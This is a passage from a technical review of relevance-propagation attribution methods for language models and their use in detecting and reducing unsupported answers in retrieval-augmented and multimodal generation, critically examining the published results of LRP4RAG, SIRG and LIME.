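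Leave-one-out and perturbation curves therefore measure different things. Leave-one-out is the right standard for predicting what happens if a user deletes one sentence from a prompt, even if it gives low scores to repeated information. Those low scores are a defect when the goal is to find the material that an answer is based on. Edin and colleagues likewise say that the choice between single and joint effects depends on the causal question.

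### Testing relevance on internal components

Activation patching avoids one of leave-one-out's problems, because it replaces an activation with one from another sensible prompt instead of removing something. If $n$ is a component's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the output, the effect of patching is

$$c(n) = \mathcal{L}(n \leftarrow n_{\text{patch}}) - \mathcal{L}(n_{\text{original}})$$

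Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching every component from one backward pass by multiplying each change in activation, $n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}$, by the gradient. RelP, which Jafari and colleagues introduced, uses the same formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP.

Both estimates were tested on 100 pairs of prompts from the name-completion task, where the second prompt swaps the two people's roles. The table shows how well each estimate correlates with the measured effects.

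| Model | Feed-forward, gradient | Feed-forward, RelP | Attention, gradient | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
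| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP comes closer to the measured effects in 23 of 24 comparisons, and many of its correlations are far higher than any that You and colleagues found for tokens. But its results are much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. One large model on one task can't establish a trend, but it is a reason not to assume a correlation of 0.95 would hold for models of the size people use.

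These results don't refute You and colleagues, because predicting the effect of swapping two names is a different task from predicting the effect of deleting a word. The results also don't settle how to treat attention. RelP's general recipe freezes the attention weights, like CP-LRP, but Jafari and colleagues used the ordinary gradient for them in these experiments. The improvement must therefore come from the rules for the other operations, mainly normalization and activation functions.

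In the product of three numbers, the halving rule helps when all three inputs are removed together, but not when only one changes. Suppose a patch changes only $x_1$, from 2 to 1. The output falls by 12, as the gradient predicts. LRP's coefficient for $x_1$, its relevance divided by its value, is 3 or 6 depending on the grouping, so LRP predicts a fall of 3 or 6. If all three inputs go to zero instead, the output falls by 24, as the LRP scores predict, while the gradient predicts a fall of 72.

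Halving is therefore right when one change affects both factors. This often happens in a gated feed-forward block, where both factors come from the same hidden state. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the general result using Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If doubling all the inputs multiplies the output by $2^k$, then gradient times input adds up to $k$ times the output. For the product of three numbers, $k$ is 3, which is why the total was 72. For a gated block with its activation function linearized, $k$ is 2, so the total doubles at every such block unless it is halved. Edin and colleagues concede that halving is too crude when a component feeds mainly one of the two factors.

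Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, this time with frozen attention weights. On subject-verb agreement, about 200 feed-forward neurons chosen by RelP reproduced almost all of the model's behavior while the other neurons were held at their average values. RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all settings and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

RelP's advantage over the ordinary gradient disappeared for larger components. On a benchmark for finding which connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks a task needs, RelP and attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.74 for random choices. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on this benchmark, although it tied with attribution patching on average.

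Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient and correct it instead. They trace most of its error to the non-linear response of later layers rather than to the patched component. Their method uses one more backward pass to estimate how much the slope changes as a component is patched. It flags components where that change is large compared with the original estimate. A five-step version cut the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

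RelP works well for shortlisting components to patch. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, all 18 neurons in the final circuit for Pythia-1B ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and integrated gradients. This check is partly circular, because a neuron that RelP left off the shortlist might never have reached the final circuit, but it suggests that a short list can be enough.

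### Why single-token scores are not enough

Better propagation rules can't remove all of these disagreements, because for some functions no set of single-input scores can predict, by addition, the effect of removing every combination of inputs. For example, if the product of three numbers is 24, setting any one, any two or all three of them to zero lowers the output by 24. Each number's score would therefore have to be 24, but any two scores would then add up to 48 instead of 24.

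| Inputs set to zero | Actual fall in output | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Sum of AttnLRP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24 | 24 | 6 or 12 |
| Two | 24 | 48 | 12 or 18 |
| All three | 24 | 72 | 24 |

Leave-one-out correctly gives the effect of removing any single token, while AttnLRP correctly gives the effect of removing all of them. Over the seven possible removals, the errors add up to 120 for leave-one-out and 72 for AttnLRP with either grouping. Scores of 12 for each token give the smallest possible total error, which is 48.

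In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) generalize this argument. They show how to compute a lower bound on the total error of any single-feature scores for a product of $d$ inputs, calculate it for up to 20 inputs, and conjecture that it grows exponentially. This growth matters less than the fact that the error can't reach zero. Their fitted curve rises by a factor of about 1.94 with each extra input, but the number of possible removals doubles, so the average error per removal falls slightly.

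The error can reach zero if groups of inputs also get scores. For the product, one group containing all three inputs gets a score of 24, which is subtracted when any of them is removed. This correctly predicts the effect of all seven possible removals. More generally, *Sum-of-Parts* proves that a sum of $m$ products needs at most $m$ groups to reach zero error.

The same approach handles the attention head with two interchangeable positions. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when their positions are visible and 0 when they are masked. The head's output is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, so each position gets a score of 1 and the pair gets a score of −1. Masking one position removes its own score and the pair's, which leaves the output unchanged. Masking both removes all three scores and lowers the output by 1. Two single-position scores could not give both results without a score for the pair.

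The groups are hard to find. A prompt of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs and more than 160,000 triples, and a language model has no explicit formula whose terms would identify the groups. *Sum-of-Parts* trains an extra module to choose groups and builds a new predictor from them, so its scores explain the new predictor rather than the original model.

Sentences are an obvious way to group tokens, and scoring them takes far fewer model runs than scoring every combination of tokens. But sentence scores only capture dependence between words in the same sentence. In "Anna lives in Paris. Ben lives in London. Anna lives in", the answer depends jointly on "Paris" and on the name "Anna", which appears in two different sentences. Capturing that dependence requires a score for the link between those sentences.

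## LRP4RAG: detecting unsupported answers from relevance totals

*LRP4RAG* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2024) combines token relevances over a whole answer to judge whether the documents in the prompt support it. This is coarser than later work that used LRP to score links between sentences. Its best detector was more accurate than the baseline methods, but that detector also has a language model reread the documents. The relevance totals alone sometimes do no better than giving every answer the same label.

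### Answers that the documents do not support

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents related to a question, and a language model answers with those documents in its prompt. The answer can still include claims that the documents contradict or never mention. These claims are called faithfulness hallucinations, even if they are true.

For *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses from six models and had people mark every unsupported span. The question-answering part has 989 everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages. Two annotators read each response, and they agreed 91.8 percent of the time on whether it contained a hallucination but only 78.8 percent on which words were hallucinated. *CORTEX* (2026), which presents another detector, calls RAGTruth the only public RAG benchmark with human annotations fine enough to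 test detection token by token.

Llama-2-7B gave unsupported answers to 510 of the 989 questions, Llama-2-13B to 399 and GPT-4 to 48. Hu and colleagues used the answers from the two Llama models, whose weights are public.

RAGTruth distinguishes information that conflicts with the passages from information that has no basis in them. In one conflict, a passage gives 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the recommended time for 3D ultrasounds and 24 to 30 weeks as the time for the best pictures. The model's answer recommends 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Low relevance for the passages might reveal baseless information, which must have come from somewhere else, but it should not reveal this conflict, because the model took the wrong numbers from the passage. Baseless information is much more common than conflicts in RAGTruth's question-answering part, which favors a detector based on relevance.

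### From a matrix to a verdict

For each answer token, LRP4RAG starts with the token's logit and propagates relevance back to the prompt. The results form a matrix in which $R_{ki}$ is the relevance of document token $i$ for answer token $k$. The backward pass takes 0.131 seconds per token, about three times as long as generating the token.

LRP4RAG uses the same softmax rule as AttnLRP, but its published rule for products omits the halving and the division by the output. For a product of 2 and 3 with a relevance of 6, AttnLRP gives each factor 3, whereas the published formula gives each one 36. This may be a misprint, but if the code follows the formula, the totals have no fixed relation to the logit. Even AttnLRP's rules lose relevance in softmax, so a low total could mean that more relevance was lost in the backward pass rather than that the model used the documents less.

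One version of LRP4RAG adds up the relevances of the tokens in each word, pools the resulting sequence to a fixed length, and trains a classifier to predict from it whether the answer is supported. For the classifier, Hu and colleagues tried a random forest, a support vector machine (SVM) and two kinds of neural network, an MLP and an LSTM.

The other version needs no training. It averages the word relevances in each sentence of the documents and keeps the top 20 percent. It also prompts a language model to pick the sentences that matter most for the question. The language model then compares the two selections with each other and with the answer, and decides whether the answer contains a hallucination.

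Hu and colleagues hoped that a mismatch between the two selections would reveal an answer based on the wrong material. In one of their examples, the model could pick out the right sentence about whom John Evelyn supported in the English Civil War, but its wrong answer drew mostly on other text. In another, the model answered incorrectly even though the high-relevance text included the two oldest schools in California, so high relevance for the right passage does not guarantee a right answer.

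### How much the totals reveal

On the RAGTruth questions, the documents had a higher median relevance for supported answers than for unsupported ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate partly because they rely less on the documents and more on what they learned in training.

Answer length could also produce this difference. Niu and colleagues found that longer responses contain more hallucinations, and that hallucinations in question answering tend to come near the end of the response. Later tokens also follow more of the model's own text, so relevance may shift from the documents to that text even when the answer is supported. Hu and colleagues do not compare answers of equal length.

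LRP4RAG first tests the difference with a simple threshold. It scales the relevances to run from 0 to 1, takes their mean, and classifies the answer as unsupported if the mean is too low. The paper does not specify whether it scales each answer's relevances separately. If it does, the mean measures how evenly relevance is spread rather than how much there is. For example, relevances of 0, 1 and 10 would have the same scaled mean as 0, 10 and 100.

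The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of this threshold and the full detectors. SelfCheckGPT, one of the comparison methods, samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the more common label | 51.6 | 59.7 |
| Best relevance threshold | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| LRP4RAG, random forest | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| LRP4RAG, MLP | 63.6 | 65.4 |
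| LRP4RAG, SVM | 69.2 | 63.6 |
| LRP4RAG, LSTM | 58.8 | 69.9 |
| LRP4RAG, language model | 73.4 | 71.7 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-7B | 61.6 | 64.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-3.5 | 54.3 | 47.9 |

On Llama-2-13B, the threshold is less than one point better than labeling every answer as supported. The classifiers do better, but the best classifier for each model is mediocre on the other model. The SVM's 69.2 percent is the best result from 49 list lengths, and the paper mentions no separate data for choosing among them. The other lengths between 50 and 250 gave 65 to 69 percent.

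The paper also reports F1, which combines precision (the share of answers assigned to the target class that belong there) and recall (the share of answers in that class that the detector finds). These scores are not comparable across methods, because they fit the published accuracies only if the target class is unsupported answers for the classifiers and supported answers for the language-model version. On Llama-2-13B, the language-model version's F1 of 75.9 is barely above the 74.7 that a detector would get by labeling every answer supported. With unsupported answers as the target, its F1 is about 66, still well above the best classifier's 55.6.

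Detectors that don't use LRP can do about as well. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth's training data and got an F1 of 68.2 for finding unsupported answers, although on a different test set that covered all six models. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) splits hidden states into separate features with an extra network and detects hallucinations from those features. On both Llama models, its detector ranks a hallucinated answer above a supported one more than 80 percent of the time.

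### What the language model adds

Hu and colleagues also tested LRP4RAG on 2,000 items from Dolly-15k, a collection of instructions with reference answers. Of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, 63.3 percent were labeled correct, so always predicting "correct" would be 63.3 percent accurate. The four classifiers had accuracies between 58.5 and 64.2 percent, which means the relevance features were almost useless here. The language-model version reached 77.2 percent, compared with 73.1 percent for a simple probe trained on hidden states.

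GPT-4 assigned the Dolly labels by comparing each answer with the reference, so they do not strictly measure support. For example, when asked what a bird called the Mauritius fody looks like, Qwen2.5-3B replied that it is rare and endangered. The document supports this reply, but it is labeled "hallucination" because it doesn't describe the bird's appearance. LRP selected mostly the sentences about the bird's endangered status, while the prompted selection covered its appearance. The mismatch between the two selections correctly flagged a bad answer, even though the document supported it.

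To find out which comparisons mattered, Hu and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Comparison removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2 |
| LRP selection with prompted selection | 73.8 |
| LRP selection with answer | 71.5 |
| Prompted selection with answer | 70.2 |

The largest drop came from removing the only comparison that doesn't involve LRP. The other two drops suggest that the LRP selection helps, but a shorter text may just be easier for a small model to check. Hu and colleagues did not try replacing the LRP selection with random sentences, or with the sentences most similar to the answer. Without such a control, the 77.2 percent is weak evidence that the relevances are faithful.

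### What pooling loses

A different group, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), attributes LRP4RAG's errors partly to how it combines scores over a whole answer, which mixes tokens that carry content, such as "15 minute", with linking tokens, such as "the", that mainly make a sentence fluent (*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*). In their heatmaps, linking tokens draw mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, while content tokens also draw on distant parts of the prompt.

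Suppose an answer has ten tokens and only one of them, "24", carries content. The matching "24" in the documents has a relevance of 0.9 for that token and zero for the other nine, so its mean is 0.09. A comma with a relevance of 0.1 for every answer token has a mean of 0.1 and ranks higher, because averaging dilutes the 0.9 with nine zeros.

Taking the maximum instead correctly ranks "24" (0.9) above the comma (0.1). But each of the nine linking tokens may also assign 0.9 to a different unimportant word in the documents. The maximum keeps all those scores, so nine irrelevant words would tie with "24". Hu, Li and colleagues show both problems on an answer about hair growth, where the maximum highlights too much of the prompt and the mean too little.

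Both kinds of pooling also discard the location of the error. Llama-2-7B's 510 unsupported answers contain 1,010 marked passages, about two each, and the rest of each answer may be well supported. A total for the whole answer can hide a single invented sentence, so Hu, Li and colleagues' own method, SIRG, scores links between passages instead.

### Raising the relevance of images and sounds

LRP4RAG is used to detect unsupported answers, while *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses relevance to change an answer as the model writes it. Its method, LIME, works on multimodal models, which convert an image or a recording into tokens and process them together with the text. These models sometimes describe objects that are not there, and Allouche and Keshet suspect that the models rely too much on the text.

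For each new token, LIME computes the AttnLRP relevance $\Phi_i$ of every input token. It then makes small changes to the keys and values in all layers to reduce

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log\frac{e^{\Phi_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\Phi_k/\tau}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $P$ is the set of image or audio tokens and $k$ runs over all input tokens. The first term falls as relevance moves from the text to the image or recording, and $\tau$ sets how sensitive it is to differences in relevance. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving them. After seven optimization steps, the model produces a token, and LIME discards the changes before starting on the next one. The model's weights stay the same.

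On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photo, LIME raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8 to 87.9 percent. The best earlier method reached 87.0 percent. In image descriptions, the share of sentences that mention a nonexistent object fell from 52 to 42.7 percent, but the model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present. On questions about sounds, the accuracy of Qwen2-Audio-7B rose from 56.2 to 63.4 percent when the absent sounds were chosen at random. Each optimization step requires the gradient of the relevances, and the full method made LLaVA 9.4 times slower.

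### Whether better answers make the relevances faithful

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) gives a reason for caution. It studied two methods that train a model to base its answers on the image regions people consider relevant. The methods raised accuracy from 40.1 percent to 48.2 and 49.1 percent, but training on irrelevant regions gave 48.0 and 49.2 percent, and training on random regions gave 48.1 and 49.1 percent. The gains came from disrupting the model's tendency to guess from the wording of the question, so they weren't evidence that it had learned to use the right regions.

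Allouche and Keshet ran similar controls, keeping the optimization the same but changing which tokens it targeted and in which direction:

| Target | Direction of change in relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.24 |
| Random tokens | Up | 83.35 |
| All image tokens | Up | 90.44 |
| All image tokens | Down | 82.65 |
| Image tokens showing the object | Up | 92.12 |
| Image tokens showing the object | Down | 79.82 |

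These results are much better evidence than higher accuracy alone, because random targets didn't help and lowering the object's relevance did the most harm. But Allouche and Keshet say the test asked only about objects that were in the image, so the right answer was always "yes", and any change that made the model answer "yes" more often would have raised its accuracy. LIME also improved accuracy on the full POPE test, which includes absent objects, but the paper reports no random or reversed controls there.

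The random control is also more similar to LIME than it looks. It picks as many tokens as there are image tokens, but from the image and text together. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 tokens, far more than a short question contains, so most of the random targets are image tokens too. The main difference is that LIME leaves out the text, so the gain may depend more on suppressing the text than on finding the right part of the image.

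Allouche and Keshet also measured how relevance changed on 100 questions. The image's share rose by an average of 0.12 for the 23 answers that LIME corrected, and by 0.03 for the 11 that stayed wrong. However, they computed relevance for whichever answer the model gave, so for a corrected answer they compared the relevance for "no" with the relevance for "yes". These could differ even if the model used the image in the same way.

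Steering a model by its relevance scores can work even if the scores are wrong. If LRP gave every image token half its correct relevance, raising those scores would still push the model toward the image. LIME's success is therefore some evidence that relevance changes in the right direction when a model uses an image more, but not that the original scores were accurate. The success also can't be attributed to LRP specifically, because Allouche and Keshet did not run the same optimization with a simpler attribution, such as gradient times input.

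## SIRG: a graph of dependence between passages

Hu, Li and colleagues released SIRG (semantic-level internal reasoning graph) in January 2026. It records which part of an answer drew on which part of the prompt, information that LRP4RAG loses by pooling relevance over the whole answer. SIRG converts token relevances into a graph of links between passages, and a small language model then checks each part of the answer against the passages linked to it. SIRG scores higher than LRP4RAG, but it is unclear how much the graph contributes, because the small model can detect unsupported text without LRP.

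### Linking and substantive tokens

In the heatmaps, linking tokens draw mostly on their own sentence, while content tokens, which Hu, Li and colleagues call substantive, also draw on distant parts of the prompt. The method starts from this difference.

Hu, Li and colleagues believe that a model hallucinates when it generates a substantive token as if it were a linking token. The model continues the sentence with something that usually fits, such as a popular name, instead of something from the documents. The token's relevances then look like those of a linking word.

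One example in the paper is a question about how to heat frozen baked scones. The answer correctly repeats the oven temperature from the passages, but then recommends "a baking tray lined with parchment paper", which none of the three passages mentions. According to the paper, the relevance of the hallucinated token is spread in the way typical of linking tokens.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is eight heatmaps, three for linking tokens, three for substantive tokens and two for hallucinated tokens. The paper doesn't report how often the pattern appears in unsupported passages or in supported ones. Position could also explain both the pattern and LRP4RAG's lower totals, because hallucinations tend to come near the end of an answer, where the model has more of its own text to draw on.

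Relying on earlier parts of the answer does not always indicate an error. For example, a closing sentence that sums up three earlier points should draw on them. Answers that draw on the documents can also be wrong, as when the answer about 3D ultrasounds took the wrong range of weeks from a passage.

### Building the graph

SIRG computes an AttnLRP relevance vector for every generated token, with one score for each earlier token in the prompt and the answer. Its published rule for attention includes the halving that LRP4RAG's formula omits.

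SIRG then cuts the text into semantic fragments, each treated as one unit of meaning. It splits the documents at line breaks and then into sentences, but splits the answer only at line breaks. An answer written as a numbered list therefore yields one fragment per item, while an answer written as a single paragraph is one fragment, however many sentences it has.

Two parsers, spaCy and Stanza, then pick out the content words in each fragment: nouns, verbs, noun phrases, names and negations. The paper's implementation notes leave verbs out of this list, so it is unclear whether a word like "preheat" counts.

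Let $E_t$ be the content words of an answer fragment $t$, and let $r_{e,w}$ be the relevance of an earlier token $w$ for content word $e$. The score of the link from a source fragment $s$ to $t$ is

$$W_{ts} = \max_{w \in s}\; \frac{1}{|E_t|}\sum_{e \in E_t} r_{e,w}$$

If a content word consists of several tokens, SIRG first averages their vectors. According to the paper's text, the maximum is taken only over content words in the source fragment, but the published formula takes it over all tokens, including commas.

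SIRG averages relevance over the answer fragment, so in the earlier example of a ten-token answer, it would average over "24" alone, and the matching "24" in the documents would keep its relevance of 0.9. It takes the maximum over the source fragment so that a long sentence doesn't dilute the relevance of the one word in it that mattered.

The sources for an answer fragment can be any document fragments or any earlier answer fragments. SIRG sets the score to zero for later fragments and for the fragment itself. In the resulting dependency graph, the nodes are fragments and every edge leads to an answer fragment.

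Most of the scores are small, so SIRG keeps only some of the edges. It can keep the $k$ highest-scoring sources for each answer fragment. It can also use an adaptive rule, which sorts the scores from highest to lowest, finds the largest drop between neighboring scores and keeps everything above it.

### How the word filter changes the graph

Suppose an answer fragment has two content words and three possible sources. Two are document fragments, $c_1$ with three tokens and $c_2$ with two. The third is an earlier answer fragment, $a_1$, with one token.

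| | Tokens of $c_1$ | Tokens of $c_2$ | Token of $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance for the first content word | 0.1, 0.6, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Relevance for the second content word | 0.1, 0.4, 0 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.1, 0.5, 0 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Edge score (maximum) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In descending order, the edge scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The largest drop comes after 0.5, so the adaptive rule keeps only the edge from $c_1$, and the graph shows a fragment that depends on the documents.

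If the parser wrongly counts a linking word as a content word, the scores change. Suppose this word has a relevance of 0.9 on $a_1$ and none on the documents. Averaging over three words instead of two gives $c_1$ a score of 0.33, $c_2$ a score of 0.13 and $a_1$ a score of 0.5, so the strongest source is now the model's own earlier text. The adaptive rule keeps both $a_1$ and $c_1$, because the largest drop is now between 0.33 and 0.13. With $k = 1$, the document fragment $c_1$ would disappear from the graph.

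A one-word difference in the parser's list, with no change in the language model, turned the fragment from one that relies on the documents into one that relies mainly on earlier output, the pattern that Hu, Li and colleagues associate with hallucination. Parsers make mistakes, and deciding which words carry content is partly a matter of judgment, but the paper doesn't test how much its graphs depend on the filter.

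### What the edge scores leave out

Edge scores don't conserve relevance because each one is a maximum. If ten tokens in one sentence have a relevance of 0.1 each, the sentence supplied a total of 1.0, but its edge score is 0.1. A sentence with a single relevant token at 0.3 gets an edge three times as strong. An edge score is therefore not a share of the relevance, and adding two edge scores doesn't give the combined contribution of two sources.

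Taking the maximum also makes the score depend on how the tokenizer splits words. A rare name split into two tokens with a relevance of 0.25 each scores 0.25, while a common name kept as one token with a relevance of 0.5 scores 0.5. LRP4RAG avoids this by adding up the relevance of each word's tokens.

The edge score also mostly ignores negative relevance. If a source sentence contains one token at 0.1 and another at −0.8, its edge score is 0.1, although on balance the sentence counted against the model's output. A document that contradicts the answer might well produce such negative scores, and a detector of unsupported claims should not ignore them.

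A more basic problem is that SIRG discards the relevance a fragment assigns to its own earlier words. Reliance on the same sentence distinguishes linking tokens in the heatmaps, so the graph omits the pattern on which Hu, Li and colleagues base their account. A fragment that draws 90 percent of its relevance from its own words gets the same ranking of sources as one that draws 10 percent, if the remaining relevance is divided among the sources in the same proportions for both.

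Every answer fragment also has at least one source, because top-$k$ always keeps $k$ edges if there are enough fragments, and the adaptive rule always keeps the strongest edge. But when a model answers from what it learned in training, the information comes from its weights, which are not a node in the graph. LRP can credit only the tokens that prompted the model to produce that information. An invented claim therefore gets edges too, and the edges alone can't show that the documents don't support it.

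### Checking fragments with AlignScore

SIRG makes its final judgment with AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports another. Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AlignScore*, report that a version with 355 million parameters matched or outperformed metrics based on ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes AlignScore as built on RoBERTa, a language model that reads text but does not generate it, and trained on data from seven kinds of task. These include question answering, fact verification and paraphrase detection, and all the data are converted into pairs of a context and a claim. Depending on the task, the label is a yes or no on whether the context supports the claim, a choice between supporting, contradicting and neutral, or a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the two match.

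For long texts, AlignScore divides the context into chunks of about 350 tokens and the claim into sentences. It scores each sentence against each chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores. It requires only the two texts, not access to the model that wrote the claim.

SIRG replaces the chunks with the sources in its graph. For each answer fragment, it joins the selected sources to the fragment and gives the combined text to a 124-million-parameter AlignScore model, fine-tuned to classify the fragment as a hallucination or not. SIRG flags the whole answer if the share of fragments classified as hallucinations exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, one such fragment is enough. For an answer with only one fragment, any $\alpha$ below 1 gives the same result.

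According to the published formula, the classifier receives the text of the sources but not the edge scores. It therefore has no direct information about whether a fragment drew more on the documents or on earlier output, although Hu, Li and colleagues present this difference as the reason for building the graph. The formula also doesn't mark which sources come from the documents. If an early fragment contains an invented fact and a later one repeats it, the early fragment may become the source for the later one, and the two texts will agree. Fine-tuning could teach the classifier to recognize the style of a model's answer, but the method doesn't ensure this.

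The paper illustrates the graph with an answer about uses for sesame seeds. One item recommends making sesame milk by "grinding the seeds into a fine powder" and mixing them with liquid. The item cites passage 2, but the graph links it to passages 1 and 3 and to the model's earlier output. Hu, Li and colleagues take this conflict as a sign of hallucination.

The graph exposes a false citation, since passage 2 is about toasting the seeds. But the human annotator objected that the instruction to grind the seeds has no basis in the documents, because passage 1 mentions that people can make their own sesame milk but doesn't explain how. If the model had cited passage 1, the citation would have matched the graph, and the instruction would still have been unsupported. Detecting this requires comparing the texts, which AlignScore does without LRP.

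### Results against LRP4RAG

Hu, Li and colleagues compared SIRG with several detectors on RAGTruth and Dolly-15k, and took some of the baseline scores from the LRP4RAG paper. The LRP4RAG rows in the table are for the version that uses a language model. The target class is supported or correct answers, so high recall means the detector correctly identified most of those answers. All figures are percentages.

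| Answers from | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth | LRP4RAG | 71.18 | 75.78 | 73.54 |
| | SIRG | 73.64 | 79.83 | 76.61 |
| Llama-2-13B, RAGTruth | LRP4RAG | 77.14 | 74.58 | 75.86 |
| | SIRG | 78.48 | 85.51 | 81.84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | LRP4RAG | 80.55 | 82.91 | 81.71 |
| | SIRG | 72.10 | 95.49 | 82.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | LRP4RAG | 79.60 | 82.20 | 80.80 |
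| | SIRG | 84.21 | 96.00 | 89.71 |

SIRG has the higher F1 in all four comparisons, but its test sets appear to be small. Its percentages for Llama-2-7B fit a set of 119 supported answers, 95 of which SIRG classified as supported, and 34 unsupported ones. Those for Llama-2-13B fit a set of 145 supported answers, 124 of which it classified as supported, and 34 unsupported ones. Each set would be about a quarter of the available data, which is plausible because SIRG needs the rest for training. On the smaller set, an F1 score has a standard error of about three points, so SIRG's three-point lead on Llama-2-7B could be due to chance. Its six-point lead on Llama-2-13B is less likely to be.

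If the test sets have the same balance of labels as the full data, SIRG's accuracy would be about 76 percent on Llama-2-7B and 77 percent on Llama-2-13B. LRP4RAG's language-model version reached 73.4 and 71.7 percent without training, whereas SIRG's classifier learned from RAGTruth's labels. Hu, Li and colleagues trained the classifier for 100 iterations and kept the version with the best F1. They mention no separate data for choosing that version, and choosing it on the test set would inflate the score.

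F1 is also a poor guide to how many hallucinations SIRG catches. Hu, Li and colleagues report that with $\alpha = 0.4$ on Llama-2-13B, SIRG approved every supported answer and had a precision of 72.86 percent. This gives an F1 of 84.3, higher than the 81.84 in the main comparison. The figures correspond to approving 145 supported answers and 54 unsupported ones. A set with RAGTruth's usual balance would contain about 98 unsupported answers, so SIRG would miss more than half of them at this setting. The strictest setting, $\alpha = 0$, is more precise but rejects more supported answers. Hu, Li and colleagues note that changing $\alpha$ has little effect on F1, and suggest choosing it according to how reliable the answers must be.

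The Dolly results are harder to interpret. The SIRG test used only questions to be answered from a given text, while the LRP4RAG test by Hu, He and colleagues also included tasks such as classification and brainstorming. The paper on SIRG doesn't report what share of its Dolly answers were correct. If the share for Qwen2.5-3B was 70 percent, a detector that approved everything would have an F1 of 82.4, slightly above SIRG's 82.17. In the LRP4RAG sample, the share was 63.3 percent. SIRG leads by half a point on this model, with recall almost 13 points higher and precision more than 8 points lower. It therefore approves more of the good answers, but a larger share of its approvals are wrong.

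On Qwen2.5-7B, SIRG has higher precision and recall than LRP4RAG. However, the reported percentages could have come from a test set with as few as 50 correct answers, and labeling every answer correct would match SIRG's F1 if 81 percent of the answers were correct.

The paper also doesn't explain how the classifier got a training label for each fragment in Dolly, where GPT-4 compared each whole answer with a reference answer. In RAGTruth, annotators marked the unsupported words, so a researcher can work out which fragments contain an error. The paper leaves fine-tuned language models out of the Dolly comparison, arguing that fitting a detector to fixed answers is pointless because generated answers vary from run to run. The same objection would apply to a SIRG classifier fine-tuned on Dolly.

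### Whether the LRP edges matter

An obvious baseline is AlignScore without LRP, fine-tuned on the same answers but given the full documents, which its chunking already allows. If that version did as well as SIRG, the graph would add nothing to detection. The January 2026 paper does not include this experiment. It also does not test replacing the LRP edges with random sources or with the sentences that share the most words with the answer fragment.

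LRP4RAG's ablation lacked a similar control, but the omission matters more for SIRG. LRP4RAG at least showed that accuracy fell when it removed comparisons involving the LRP selection. Every SIRG result depends on both the LRP edges and a trained text classifier.

The experiment on the number of sources offers a hint. On Llama-2-13B, Hu, Li and colleagues trained a classifier for each of several edge rules. Recall changed as follows:

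| Rule for keeping edges | Recall | Supported answers approved, out of 145 |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 84.82 | 123 |
| $k = 5$ | 87.58 | 127 |
| $k = 10$ | 91.03 | 132 |
| $k = 15$ | 91.72 | 133 |
| $k = 20$ | 89.65 | 130 |
| Adaptive | 85.51 | 124 |

The counts are inferred from the percentages. The paper reports that F1 also peaked at $k = 15$. The adaptive rule usually kept only one or two sources, which Hu, Li and colleagues say gave the classifier too little information. The adaptive rule's recall is identical to SIRG's in the main comparison on Llama-2-13B, so the main results probably come from this rule, even though $k = 15$ worked better.

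Fifteen sources is a lot for RAGTruth. The three passages in the scone example contain only 12 sentences in total, so $k = 15$ could include all of them. The sesame passages contain about 20. The best setting for SIRG may therefore give AlignScore most of the text in the documents, in which case LRP does little more than remove a few sentences.

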